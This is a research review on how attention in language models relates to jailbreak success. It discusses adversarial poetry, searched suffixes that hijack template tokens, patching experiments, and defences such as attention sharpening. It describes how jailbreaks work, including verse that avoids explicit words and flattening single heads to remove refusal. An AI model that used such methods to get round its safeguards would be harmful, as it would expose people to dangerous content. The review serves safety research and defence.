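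The framed prompt's score predicted success much better than the change in score between the plain and framed prompts. Of the 95 requests that Llama refused in plain form, 23 succeeded with the framing. For these successes, the framed prompt's score had an AUROC of 0.25, while the change in score had an AUROC of 0.42, much closer to chance. The attention rate also compares a request before and after an attack. If it behaves like this score, the size of its fall may predict success less well than the amount of attention left after the attack.

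Even among the plain requests, the five that succeeded tended to have low scores, with an AUROC of 0.13. Five successes are very few, but the pattern suggests a cause unrelated to the attack. The model may treat some requests as milder, which would both lower their scores and make the model more likely to answer them.

Luo and colleagues also checked for dilution. The framing reduced attention to the system part of the prompt from 0.383 to 0.225. They divided the attention on their inserted vectors by the attention on the whole system part, which always contains 13 tokens. Extra text elsewhere dilutes both numbers equally, so its effect cancels out. Successful attacks still had a lower ratio than failed ones.

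The pattern did not appear in Mistral, where a score built from the model's own attention weights had an AUROC of 0.47 for attack success, which is about chance. Mistral had already complied with 68% of the plain requests, so there was little for the attack to change, and the framing raised compliance only to 70%. The success labels also depend on the judge. A second automated judge counted only 14 of Llama's 27 harmful answers as successes, although Llama's AUROC remained 0.22.

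The same internal measurements were more informative when Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on successful and failed jailbreaks instead of harmful and harmless requests. The classifier predicted success on Llama with an AUROC of 0.93, or 0.88 for a type of framing absent from its training data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks it reached 0.73, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Attention can therefore help predict success, but on that collection much of the information it provides is also in the wording.

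### Attention to the request and attention to formatting

Hu and colleagues measured attention to the harmful request, not to formatting. A low attention rate shows that the request received less attention, but not whether that attention went to template tokens, a sink or the attack's own words. They treated all the text around the request as a single block, though it can include layout and output-format directives. The 60 searched tokens in their main attack also aren't formatting in the usual sense.

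Ben-Tov and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of formatting. They added different endings to the same 30 harmful requests, including random text, an irrelevant passage, a directive about the style of the answer and suffixes found by automated search. In the upper half of the layers, the searched suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind of ending. When these suffixes succeeded, the request contributed very little. An ordinary formatting directive therefore does not dominate the model's attention output as these suffixes do. Since the directives were not part of the attacks, the comparison doesn't show whether a successful jailbreak draws more attention to its formatting than a failed one.

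## Predicting jailbreak success from attention in poems and prose

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether attention to a prompt's form predicts a jailbreak, because it compares successful and failed attacks within a single literary style. The researchers gave one model about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and the same requests as poems, and recorded its attention while it answered. They then trained probes on the attention weights to tell poems from prose and unsafe answers from safe ones. The probes almost always identified a poem, but were only moderately better than guessing at identifying an unsafe answer. Formatting here mostly means literary style, although the measurements also cover punctuation and line breaks.

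### Harmful requests in verse

The study grew out of earlier work by the same group, at Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tried 20 handwritten poems on 25 models, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark into verse, which raised the average attack success rate from 8.08% to 43.07%. The converted prompts are better evidence than the handwritten poems because each has a prose version for comparison. The judges counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so not every success produced usable instructions.

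The effect is less universal than the title suggests. Rewriting the prompts as poems raised the success rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but only 3 for Anthropic's, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the poems and the largest to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may be worse at working out what a metaphor refers to. If so, a poem can fail as an attack either because the model recognised the harm or because it didn't understand the request, and both outcomes count as safe.

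Prompts in other literary styles can also jailbreak models. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reported a 71.3% success rate for 40 short stories on 26 models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested tales and four other styles on 31 models, and found that rewriting prompts in these styles raised the success rate from 3.84% to about 55%. The prompts in both studies also gave the model a task, such as interpreting the text, so the success rates don't measure the effect of style alone. They may also be out of date for some newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three recent Anthropic models resist framing well, and that most successful attacks on them adapt to the model's replies.

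The paper on tales proposed the attention experiment. It hypothesized that poems and tales produce different attention patterns from plain requests with the same intent, and suggested that such changes could weaken a model's safety training. The later study found this difference in attention, but much less evidence linking it to jailbreak success.

### The prompts and the answers

Sorokoletova and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. The prose prompts came from AILuminate, and DeepSeek-R1 again wrote the poems. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked the judgments.

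| Prompts | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 in prose | 1,072 | 125 | 10.44% |
| 1,200 in verse | 637 | 563 | 46.92% |

Style may not account for the whole increase. The instructions to DeepSeek-R1 covered each poem's request as well as its style, so some poems may ask for something more specific than the prose did. In a separate set of 20 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand and used to set up their method, the model gave unsafe answers to 7 poems and 6 prose prompts. This set is too small to contradict the main result, but it suggests that verse does not always help an attacker.

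### Taking the poems apart

Before turning to attention, Sorokoletova and colleagues tested which features of a poem affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. They took 30 pairs in which the poem had succeeded and the prose had failed. They then removed poetic devices from the poems and added the same devices to the prose, first one at a time and also in combination. The devices were sound effects, word choice, syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery.

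No single device determined the outcome. Changing one device changed the safety label in about 16% of cases on average, in both directions. Removing the rhyme scheme made 5 of the 30 poems fail, and adding one made 7 of the 30 prose prompts succeed.

In those seven cases, however, rhyme was not the real cause, since making the lines rhyme had meant replacing explicit words with milder synonyms. For example, someone who wants a bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of a detective novel might have to replace "murderer" with a vaguer word that fits the verse. The researchers therefore tested vocabulary directly. Moving the explicit terms from the prose to the poems consistently changed the safety labels, while exchanging moderately neutral words did not.

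They conclude that these jailbreaks work by accumulating stylistic irregularities and avoiding explicit vocabulary. The evidence is stronger for vocabulary than for accumulation. With 30 pairs, a result of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 35%. Any rewording might also change some answers, and the paper gives no rate for neutral rewordings to compare with the 16%. In its most detailed example, the attack kept working after several devices were removed and failed only once almost nothing poetic was left. By then the metaphors that had replaced explicit words were gone too, so the example can't distinguish between the two explanations.

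### From millions of weights to 72 numbers

A probe needs the same number of inputs for every prompt, but longer prompts produce more attention weights. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and the researchers recorded attention during the first 50 tokens of every answer. That gives 80,000 weights for each prompt token, or eight million for a 100-token prompt. The researchers reduced each prompt's weights to 72 numbers in four steps.

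First, for each prompt token, layer and step of the answer, they kept only the largest weight across the 40 heads. The results no longer sum to 1, because different heads can supply the maximum for different tokens.

Next they divided the answer into early, middle and late phases of 17, 17 and 16 tokens, and averaged within each phase.

In the third step, the researchers used the 20 pairs from the setup stage to measure how similar the layers' attention patterns were, then clustered the layers by that similarity. With the layers numbered from 0, the four groups were layer 0, layers 1 to 4, layers 5 and 6, and layers 7 to 39. The groups were the same for poems and prose.

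Finally, they sorted the prompt's tokens into six categories and averaged over the tokens in each:

| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Figurative | Metaphors and other words not meant literally |
| Harmful payload | The part that asks for something harmful |
| Setup | Text in neither of the first two categories |
| Technical | Specialist vocabulary |
| Function words | Articles, prepositions, pronouns and similar words |
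| Punctuation | Punctuation marks and line breaks |

Language models labelled the figurative, harmful and technical passages, and fixed rules assigned the other labels. A token can belong to several categories. Chat-template tokens have no category of their own, so the study does not test whether attention to the template predicts jailbreak success.

For a phase P, a layer group C and the set S of tokens in one category, the resulting number is

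$$x_{P,C,S}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|C|\,|S|}\sum_{t\in P}\sum_{\ell\in C}\sum_{i\in S}\max_h a_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where a is the attention weight from step t of the answer to prompt token i, and the vertical bars give the size of each set. Three phases, four layer groups and six categories make 72 numbers. One of them, for example, is the average attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the first 17 tokens of the answer.

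### What the probes could tell

The main probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 72 numbers by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty during training set the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero. The researchers trained the probe on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. For the format probe, they kept both versions of each request in the same fifth, so that no request appeared in both the training and test sets.

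One probe predicted whether a prompt was a poem. Two more predicted whether the answer was unsafe, one for prose and one for poems. Only about a tenth of the prose prompts produced unsafe answers, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would have been about 90% accurate on prose. The researchers therefore used 122 safe and 122 unsafe prose cases, and repeated the test with five different selections of safe cases.

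| Prediction | Prompts | Accuracy from always giving the commoner answer | Probe's accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of a small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | All | 50% | 98.5% | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| Safe or unsafe | Prose | 50% | 67.3% | 0.709 | 63.8% |
| Safe or unsafe | Poems | 53% | 65.8% | 0.722 | 67.1% |

The safety probes did clearly better than chance but are far from reliable. The prose result is also unstable. Its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.10 between tests, each of which used only about 49 prompts. The neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, did no better overall.

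Attention contained a great deal of information about whether a prompt was a poem and a little about whether it would succeed as a jailbreak. These two kinds of information were mostly separate, since the two safety probes relied on largely different numbers from the format probe.

### Why punctuation gives the format away

The format probe relied most on attention to punctuation, followed by function words. High average attention to either one predicted prose. Attention to figurative language predicted poetry, especially in layers 5 and 6 early in the answer. Attention to setup in those layers, also early in the answer, predicted prose.

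Punctuation is probably important because poems contain far more of it, especially if line breaks count. Suppose a head puts a total weight of 0.12 on punctuation in both a prose request and a poem. If the prose has three marks, the average weight per mark is 0.04. If the poem has 24 commas, full stops and line breaks, the average is 0.005, which is eight times lower even though the total is the same. Taking the maximum over heads weakens this effect, since different heads can attend to different tokens, but is unlikely to remove it.

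Length probably affects the other categories too, because the poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged over tokens to correct for the size of each category, but this doesn't correct for dilution. If a head spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt, a typical poem token would receive about 30% as much as a typical prose token. When the researchers plotted the 72 numbers in three dimensions, the poems formed a tight cluster and the prose prompts were scattered. Dilution could produce this pattern, because it pushes the averages for long prompts towards zero. A probe trained on prompt length alone would show how much of the 98.5% comes from length, but the paper doesn't include one.

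The categories may also reveal the format. A prose request without metaphors has no figurative tokens to average over, so the averages for that category have to be set to some fixed value. That value would identify the prompt as prose without any information from attention.

The ranking of the categories also calls for caution because it comes from a second version of the probe, which used the attention values on their original scale with a different penalty. This version favours categories whose values differ most in absolute terms, and punctuation and function words tend to receive a lot of attention in any text.

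Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises poetic form, so a failure to recognise it can't explain the jailbreaks. The model probably does recognise poems, but a probe that may be detecting length, line breaks or missing categories is weak evidence of that. Probes trained on a model's internal vectors have a similar problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe on an early layer, meant to detect harmful prompts. The probe distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

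The format probe isn't an attack detector either. Every prompt in the main dataset is a harmful request, so the probe never had to distinguish an adversarial poem from a harmless one.

### Why safety has to be tested within each format

Training one safety probe on all 2,397 prompts would give a misleading result, because the probe could score well just by telling poems from prose. A rule that ignores attention could predict that every poem will succeed and every prose prompt will fail. It would be right about 563 poems and 1,072 prose prompts, or 68% of the total. Its AUROC would be about 0.72, because 82% of the successful prompts are poems but only 37% of the failed ones are.

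This rule does as well on the pooled data as the attention probe does within poems. A probe could get the same pooled score just by recognising poems. Within poems or within prose, the rule gives every prompt the same prediction, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. Only the separate tests can therefore show that attention contains information about success beyond the format.

That information may still not be specific to attention. Some subjects produce unsafe answers more often than others. In the earlier test on 25 models, poems about privacy violations succeeded 53% of the time and poems asking for sexual content 37%. The 72 numbers depend partly on how many technical or harmful words a prompt contains, which could reveal its subject. Sorokoletova and colleagues report no probe trained on the words of the prompts, so it is unclear how close a text classifier would come to 0.72. But wording is an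 unreliable guide. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, in one collection, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Attention to the harmful part of the request was the most useful category in both safety probes. Several other categories predicted opposite outcomes in poems and prose. For example, more attention to figurative or technical language predicted a safe answer in poems but an unsafe one in prose. A rule learned from prose could mispredict the outcome for a poem.

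Attention to punctuation was a more consistent predictor, with more attention predicting a safe answer in both formats. Of the study's results, this comes closest to linking attention to layout with susceptibility. But the safety probes had much smaller weights than the format probe, and length could again explain the result. Longer poems will have lower average attention to punctuation, and they may also succeed more often, perhaps because they hide the request better.

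### An answer already under way

The study measures attention during the first 50 tokens of the answer, when the model may already be refusing or complying. The safety probes therefore don't predict the outcome from the prompt alone, and part of what they detect may be the effect of writing a refusal.

Only the first of the 50 steps avoids this problem, and the 72 numbers average it with the next 16 steps. The early phase was the most informative for safety, but this doesn't show that the information was present before the answer began. A forecast would require a probe trained on the first step alone.

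The timing also makes the low scores more surprising. A person can usually recognise a refusal from its first sentence, so classifying an answer using attention over its first 50 tokens should be easier than forecasting the outcome before the answer begins. One explanation is that many safe answers don't begin as refusals. The model may start by discussing the poem's imagery and never give harmful details, so the first 50 tokens could look much like those of an unsafe answer. Another explanation is that the 72 numbers omit most of the information that attention contains about the answer.

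### What individual heads might show

Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that safety depends less on attention than on the MLPs and the residual stream. There is some evidence that jailbreaks leave traces in the residual stream. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Llama model trained to rely on several separate refusal signals there, jailbreaks weakened five of them by 10% to 58%. But attention contributes to the residual stream, so a signal there doesn't rule out an equally good signal in the weights of particular heads.

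The method of Sorokoletova and colleagues could easily miss such heads. Suppose one head gives a harmful word a weight of 0.60 when the model refuses and 0.10 when it complies, while another head in the same layer always gives that word 0.65. The maximum is 0.65 in both cases, so it doesn't show the first head's change. Even if the first head supplied the maximum, a change in layer 7 or above would be averaged with 32 other layers.

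That last group contains most of the model's layers, which probably don't all do the same thing. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a separate probe on each layer's internal vectors to detect harmful content, and accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that averaging internal vectors over a whole sequence was not enough for robust jailbreak detection, and instead looked for refusal information at particular layers and tokens. Neither study measured attention weights, but both suggest that broad averages can hide relevant differences.

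Luo and colleagues predicted jailbreak success on Llama with an AUROC of 0.93 using attention from selected heads, although they used a different kind of attack and inserted extra vectors into the prompt. Analyzing each head in Qwen3-14B might also do much better than 0.72. But 1,600 heads, three phases and six categories would give 28,800 numbers for only 1,200 poems, so some patterns could appear by chance. To guard against this, the researchers would need to choose the important heads using only the training prompts, then test them on other poems of similar length. A good result would overturn the conclusion that attention predicts success poorly. It would not make the format a better predictor, because every prompt in a set of poems has the same format.

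The findings may also be specific to Qwen3-14B. Sorokoletova and colleagues expect similar mechanisms elsewhere because adversarial poems work on many models, but the size of the effect varies greatly from model to model, and two models could fail on the same poem for different reasons. With reasoning turned on, the first 50 tokens would usually be part of the model's reasoning rather than its answer, so the same measurement would cover a different stage. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on another model or a detailed reply to the study.

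## Interventions on attention and template tokens

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded attention weights without changing them, so their study of poems could not show whether attention affected the outcome of a jailbreak or only correlated with it. With full access to a model, researchers can block information flow between two parts of a prompt, or replace what the model has stored at a token, and see whether a refusal turns into an answer. Several of these experiments concern the template region, the tokens directly before the model's reply.

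### Knockout and patching

Attention knockout blocks a path between two positions by setting their attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The weight becomes zero, so the head can't copy anything along that path. The other weights grow because they still have to sum to 1. For example, if a head's weights are 0.2 on the request, 0.5 on an adversarial suffix and 0.3 on the template, knocking out the suffix raises the request to 0.4 and the template to 0.6. Part of the knockout's effect may come from this extra attention to the remaining tokens.

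Activation patching replaces information instead of blocking it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the second prompt but replace the vector at one layer and position with the one from the first prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

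Knockout tests whether a path is necessary, and patching tests whether a piece of information is sufficient. Both can mislead, because a knockout may have no effect if the same information also travels by another path, and a patch may combine internal values that no real prompt would produce together.

To measure the effect of a patch, Leong and colleagues use a score m for how ready the model is to comply, and calculate

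$$\mathrm{IE}=m(\text{harmful request, with patch})-m(\text{harmful request})$$

where IE stands for indirect effect. They then divide it by the difference in m between a harmless and a harmful request. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot scores −4 when someone asks for the murderer's name and +6 when someone asks how many pages the novel has. If a patch from the second question raises the first question's score to +3, the indirect effect is 7 and the normalised effect is 0.7. The patch has closed 70% of the gap.

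### Refusal and the template region

Leong and colleagues studied six safety-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families, plus Llama 2 and Mistral. They paired each harmful request from a standard test set with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, so length couldn't explain differences in attention. They then measured each head's attention from the last position to the request and to the template region, and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

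In all six models, some heads gave the template region much more attention when the request was harmful, and few gave it much less. Attention to the request itself showed the reverse pattern. One head in Llama 3 8B attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but mainly to the role name "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

The averages over all heads are less uniform. Leong and colleagues give them for two models, as the change in attention share from harmless to harmful requests:

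| Model | First token | Other tokens before the request | Request | Template region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.150 | +0.003 | −0.178 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.000 | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |

In Llama 3, nearly all the attention that the request lost went to the template region. In Llama 2, most of it went to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, so many heads probably became less active instead of attending to the template. The harmful and harmless requests differ in subject, so some heads may respond to the subject and not the harm. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would make a stricter comparison.

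Leong and colleagues used patching to test whether the template region influences refusal. Their compliance score was based on a direction in the final layer's vectors that separates harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. For each harmful request, they replaced the value vectors, which hold what a head can copy from each token, with those from the matching harmless request. They did this either only at the request's tokens or only at the template tokens before the last position. Patching a few important heads at the template tokens greatly increased the compliance score, while patching the request's tokens had little effect. In most models, a large gap remained however many heads they patched.

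By the time of the patch, the template tokens already contained information from the request, so patching the request's tokens changed only what the last position could read directly from those tokens. The result therefore does not show that the models did not use the request. It suggests that information about harm mostly travels from the request to the template tokens and from there to the last position. Leong and colleagues call this reliance on the template tokens "template-anchored safety alignment".

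The patch also replaced what the heads copied but didn't change where they attended. The study therefore provides evidence that attention shifts to the template and that the template's contents affect refusal, but it doesn't establish a link between them. Testing for one would require moving the attention back to the request and checking whether the model still refuses.

Other patching experiments also find refusal information before the last token. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, narrow patches in models with 3 billion parameters restored refusal in up to about 60% of cases when centred on an earlier token, where the refusal signal begins, compared with about 30% for the final token. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the smallest patches that make a jailbroken model refuse. In early layers the useful tokens were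 mostly in the request, and in middle layers more were in the template region. The paper also reports a strong shift towards punctuation in the middle layers, but it counts every token in the template region as punctuation, so the two findings are largely the same.

### Moving the harm check into the reply

A compliance score measures only the start of a decision, so Leong and colleagues also examined complete replies. They left a harmful request in place but gave the model template values from a harmless one while it answered. The models then complied about as often as under established jailbreaks, and the two Llama 3 models complied more often. This intervention requires control of the model's internals, so an ordinary chatbot user can't carry it out. One reply began with a remark about a maths problem before turning to the harmful request, probably because information from the harmless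 prompt had leaked in. The template tokens therefore evidently carry other information about a request besides whether it is safe.

The researchers then compared successful and failed jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B. They trained probes to detect harmfulness in the residual stream at each layer and template token. In failed attacks, the share of vectors that the probes classified as harmful was low in early layers but rose sharply in the middle ones, to about the level for a plain harmful request. In successful attacks, it rose only a little. Forecasting whether an attack will succeed requires a difference like this, but this one is in the vectors at the template tokens, and the attention weights on those tokens could be the same in both cases.

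If a jailbreak works by keeping harmfulness information out of the template region, checking for harm again during the reply might stop it. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on the template tokens could also recognise harmful replies. They ran one of these probes while the model generated its reply. Whenever the probe's score exceeded a threshold, they added the harmfulness direction to the residual stream, which pushes the model towards refusing. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

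| Model | Attack | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Handwritten role-play prompt | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Suffixes written by a trained model | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompts refined by another model | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Handwritten role-play prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Suffixes written by a trained model | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompts refined by another model | 56.6 | 16.2 |

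These reductions are large, but they are weak evidence that reliance on the template was the original weakness, because pushing a model towards refusal whenever its reply looks harmful should help regardless of why the attack worked. The researchers also chose the probe using successful jailbreaks of the last two kinds, though on different requests, and they don't report how often the method makes the model refuse harmless prompts. They describe the method as a proof of concept that leaves the underlying shortcut in place, and they don't claim that every model with safety training has this weakness.

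### Blocking a suffix from the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the path from an adversarial suffix to the template region. Their suffixes came from an automated search. For Gemma2-2B, they tested 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single harmful request, on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time, in all layers. Blocking the path to the template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking the path to parts of the reply did so only occasionally.

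Some of this follows from the structure of a transformer. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last template token, and the suffix comes directly before the template. If the template tokens can't attend to the suffix, the suffix can't affect the content of that first token. It can't act through the request either, because the causal mask stops the request from attending to later text. For the first token, the knockout is therefore nearly equivalent to deleting the suffix, so one would expect a refusal.

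Later tokens in the reply could still attend to the suffix directly, but this was not enough for the attack to succeed. To test whether the attack failed only because the reply no longer began with an agreement, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening themselves. Even then, blocking the path to the template made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes. The information stored at the template tokens evidently continues to affect the reply after its opening words.

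They also tried the reverse, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Across 300 such pairs, this made most of the failed attacks succeed. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply raised the success rate slightly, and extending it further added little.

Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this to the path from the suffix. But an attention output at a template token combines information from the suffix, the request and everything else before it, and the patch transfers all of it. Patching only the suffix's contribution would be a more exact test. Still, the experiment shows that changing the attention outputs at a few formatting tokens can turn a refusal into compliance without changing the words of the prompt.

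### Suffix dominance and its suppression

As measured by the dominance score, a suffix found by search accounted for nearly all of the attention output at the last template token in some layers of Gemma2-2B, and the request's contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

Of six kinds of ending compared, including formatting directives, only the searched suffixes reached such high dominance. All were about 20 tokens long, so length can't explain the difference. The searched suffixes' dominance was unusual even compared with that of handwritten jailbreaks, which suggests that an attack can succeed without such extreme dominance.

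In layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, a suffix's dominance had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) with the number of requests it works on. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62, with a wider interval of 0.46 to 0.74 because the researchers used only 100 suffixes. Gemma's first and last layers showed no such correlation. Dominance can help compare suffixes before the model has written anything, but a correlation of 0.55 means that the ranking by dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranking by success.

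Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether hijacking matters by weakening it. They looked at all the contributions that attention heads copy from tokens in the user's message to template tokens, selected the 1% with the largest attention weights, and multiplied those contributions by 0.1. This is equivalent to reducing those attention weights after the softmax without giving the difference to other tokens. The method requires no training and can be used without knowing which part of the message is the suffix.

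The table shows the results in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
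| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

All three models start at 60% because the researchers built each set of 1,500 prompts from 60% successful attacks, 20% failed ones and 20% borderline cases. The baseline therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. The reduction is still meaningful, because the models always generated the most probable next token and would have given the same replies again without the intervention.

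This is some of the best evidence that attention weights contribute to a jailbreak, since changing a small number of them stops most attacks. But searched suffixes may just be fragile, as SmoothLLM, the defence that randomly alters parts of a prompt, also breaks many of them. Shrinking a random 1% of contributions, or 1% with average attention weights, would show whether targeting large weights matters. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation because the effect on ordinary tasks was small, though a suffix may be easier to disrupt than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

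Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on existing suffixes, not on suffixes searched for while it was active. Their results also cover only one family of attacks. It is unclear whether the method would help against a fairy tale that conceals a request for a novel's ending, where no short string of tokens dominates the template.

### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues designed a defence, Attention Sharpening, to counter the loss of attention to a harmful request that they had observed during jailbreaks. It changes how the tokens of the reply distribute their attention over the prompt. If s is the usual score before the softmax, and A is the total attention that a head at position t gives to the prompt, the new weight on prompt token i is

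$$a'_{t,i}=A\cdot\frac{\exp(s_{t,i}/T)}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\exp(s_{t,j}/T)}$$

The temperature T changes nothing at 1. Below 1, it makes large attention weights larger and small ones smaller. The total attention on the prompt stays the same.

The researchers chose a temperature for each of four models and tested the models on jailbreaks from four methods. The last two columns give AlpacaEval win rates, and all figures are percentages.

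| Model | Attack success without sharpening | With sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Average | 100 | 51 | 83.2 | 80.7 |

The 100% again results from selection, because Hu and colleagues used only prompts that had already succeeded. Their models generated text with some randomness, so a few of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try without any defence. The true effect is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. The Token Highlighter defence did slightly better on average, with 48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9%, but sharpening needs almost no extra computation.

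In another test, the researchers ran the automated search for suffixes directly against the defended models. The average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the reduction came from models that had been easy to attack. Success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63% to 11% at 0.2, while on Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 11% to 9%.

Attention Sharpening is a partial defence against jailbreaks, but its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. Hu and colleagues expect it to help in two opposite cases. If attention concentrates on the harmful request, the model should detect the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the attack's own text instead, the model should attend too little to the request to give a relevant harmful answer. Either effect could lower attack success, so a drop can't show that the defence works by restoring attention to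 the request.

The formula doesn't necessarily increase attention to the request. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to one token of the attack, 0.2 to each of two tokens in the request and the remaining 0.2 to the reply so far. At a temperature of 0.5, the attack token's share rises to 0.53 and the request's total share falls from 0.40 to 0.27, although the defence was designed to increase the request's share.

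Attention sinks suggest another explanation. For example, a head might give the first token 0.60 of its attention, spread 0.24 evenly over an 80-token request, and give the rest to formatting and template tokens. If the rescaling covers the first token, as it does in the formula, a temperature of 0.5 raises that token's share to 0.99 and cuts the request's to 0.002. Since sinks contribute almost nothing to a head's output, the head then has almost no effect. Sharpening could therefore weaken many heads that carry information from the attack, without restoring attention to the request in any of them.

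These explanations make different predictions. If sharpening restores attention to the request, the attention rate should rise and the failed attacks should end in refusals. If it makes the model lose track of the request, the replies should be off topic. Hu and colleagues evaluated the defence by attack success, which can't distinguish these outcomes because it counts both refusals and off-topic replies as failed attacks.

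### Attention heads that support refusal

All of these interventions affect many heads at once. To find individual heads that refusals depend on, Zhou, Yu and colleagues changed one head at a time in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024). They either flattened the head's attention, so that it attended equally to the current token and every earlier one, or left its attention weights alone and reduced its output to almost nothing.

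Flattening a single attention head in Llama 2 7B, chosen separately for each harmful request, raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, which comes from the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. Flattening one head chosen for a whole dataset raised the rate in Llama 2 by 63 percentage points on one set of requests and 58 on another. Silencing a head chosen in the same way changed the rate by at most one point. Most heads had no noticeable effect on safety, and flattening the important ones only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

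Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract information crucial for safety. They suggest that silencing a head does little because redundant parts of the model can take over. But redundancy should also protect the model when the head's attention is flat, since the head doesn't extract the information then either. The difference more likely arises because a flattened head still writes to the residual stream. It adds an average of everything in the prompt where later layers normally receive something specific, and this may do more damage than adding nothing. The ten most important heads by one method overlapped little with the ten most important by the other.

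The experiment shows that changing where one head attends can determine whether a model refuses, but not that jailbreaks change attention in this way, because few prompts would make a head attend equally to every token.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, instead ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction at the last position. This direction, taken from Arditi and colleagues, is the difference between a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. In tests with 50 harmful requests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, silencing even a moderate number of high-ranking heads greatly increased the rate of harmful replies. Silencing around 200 of about a thousand heads made the output very short or incoherent.

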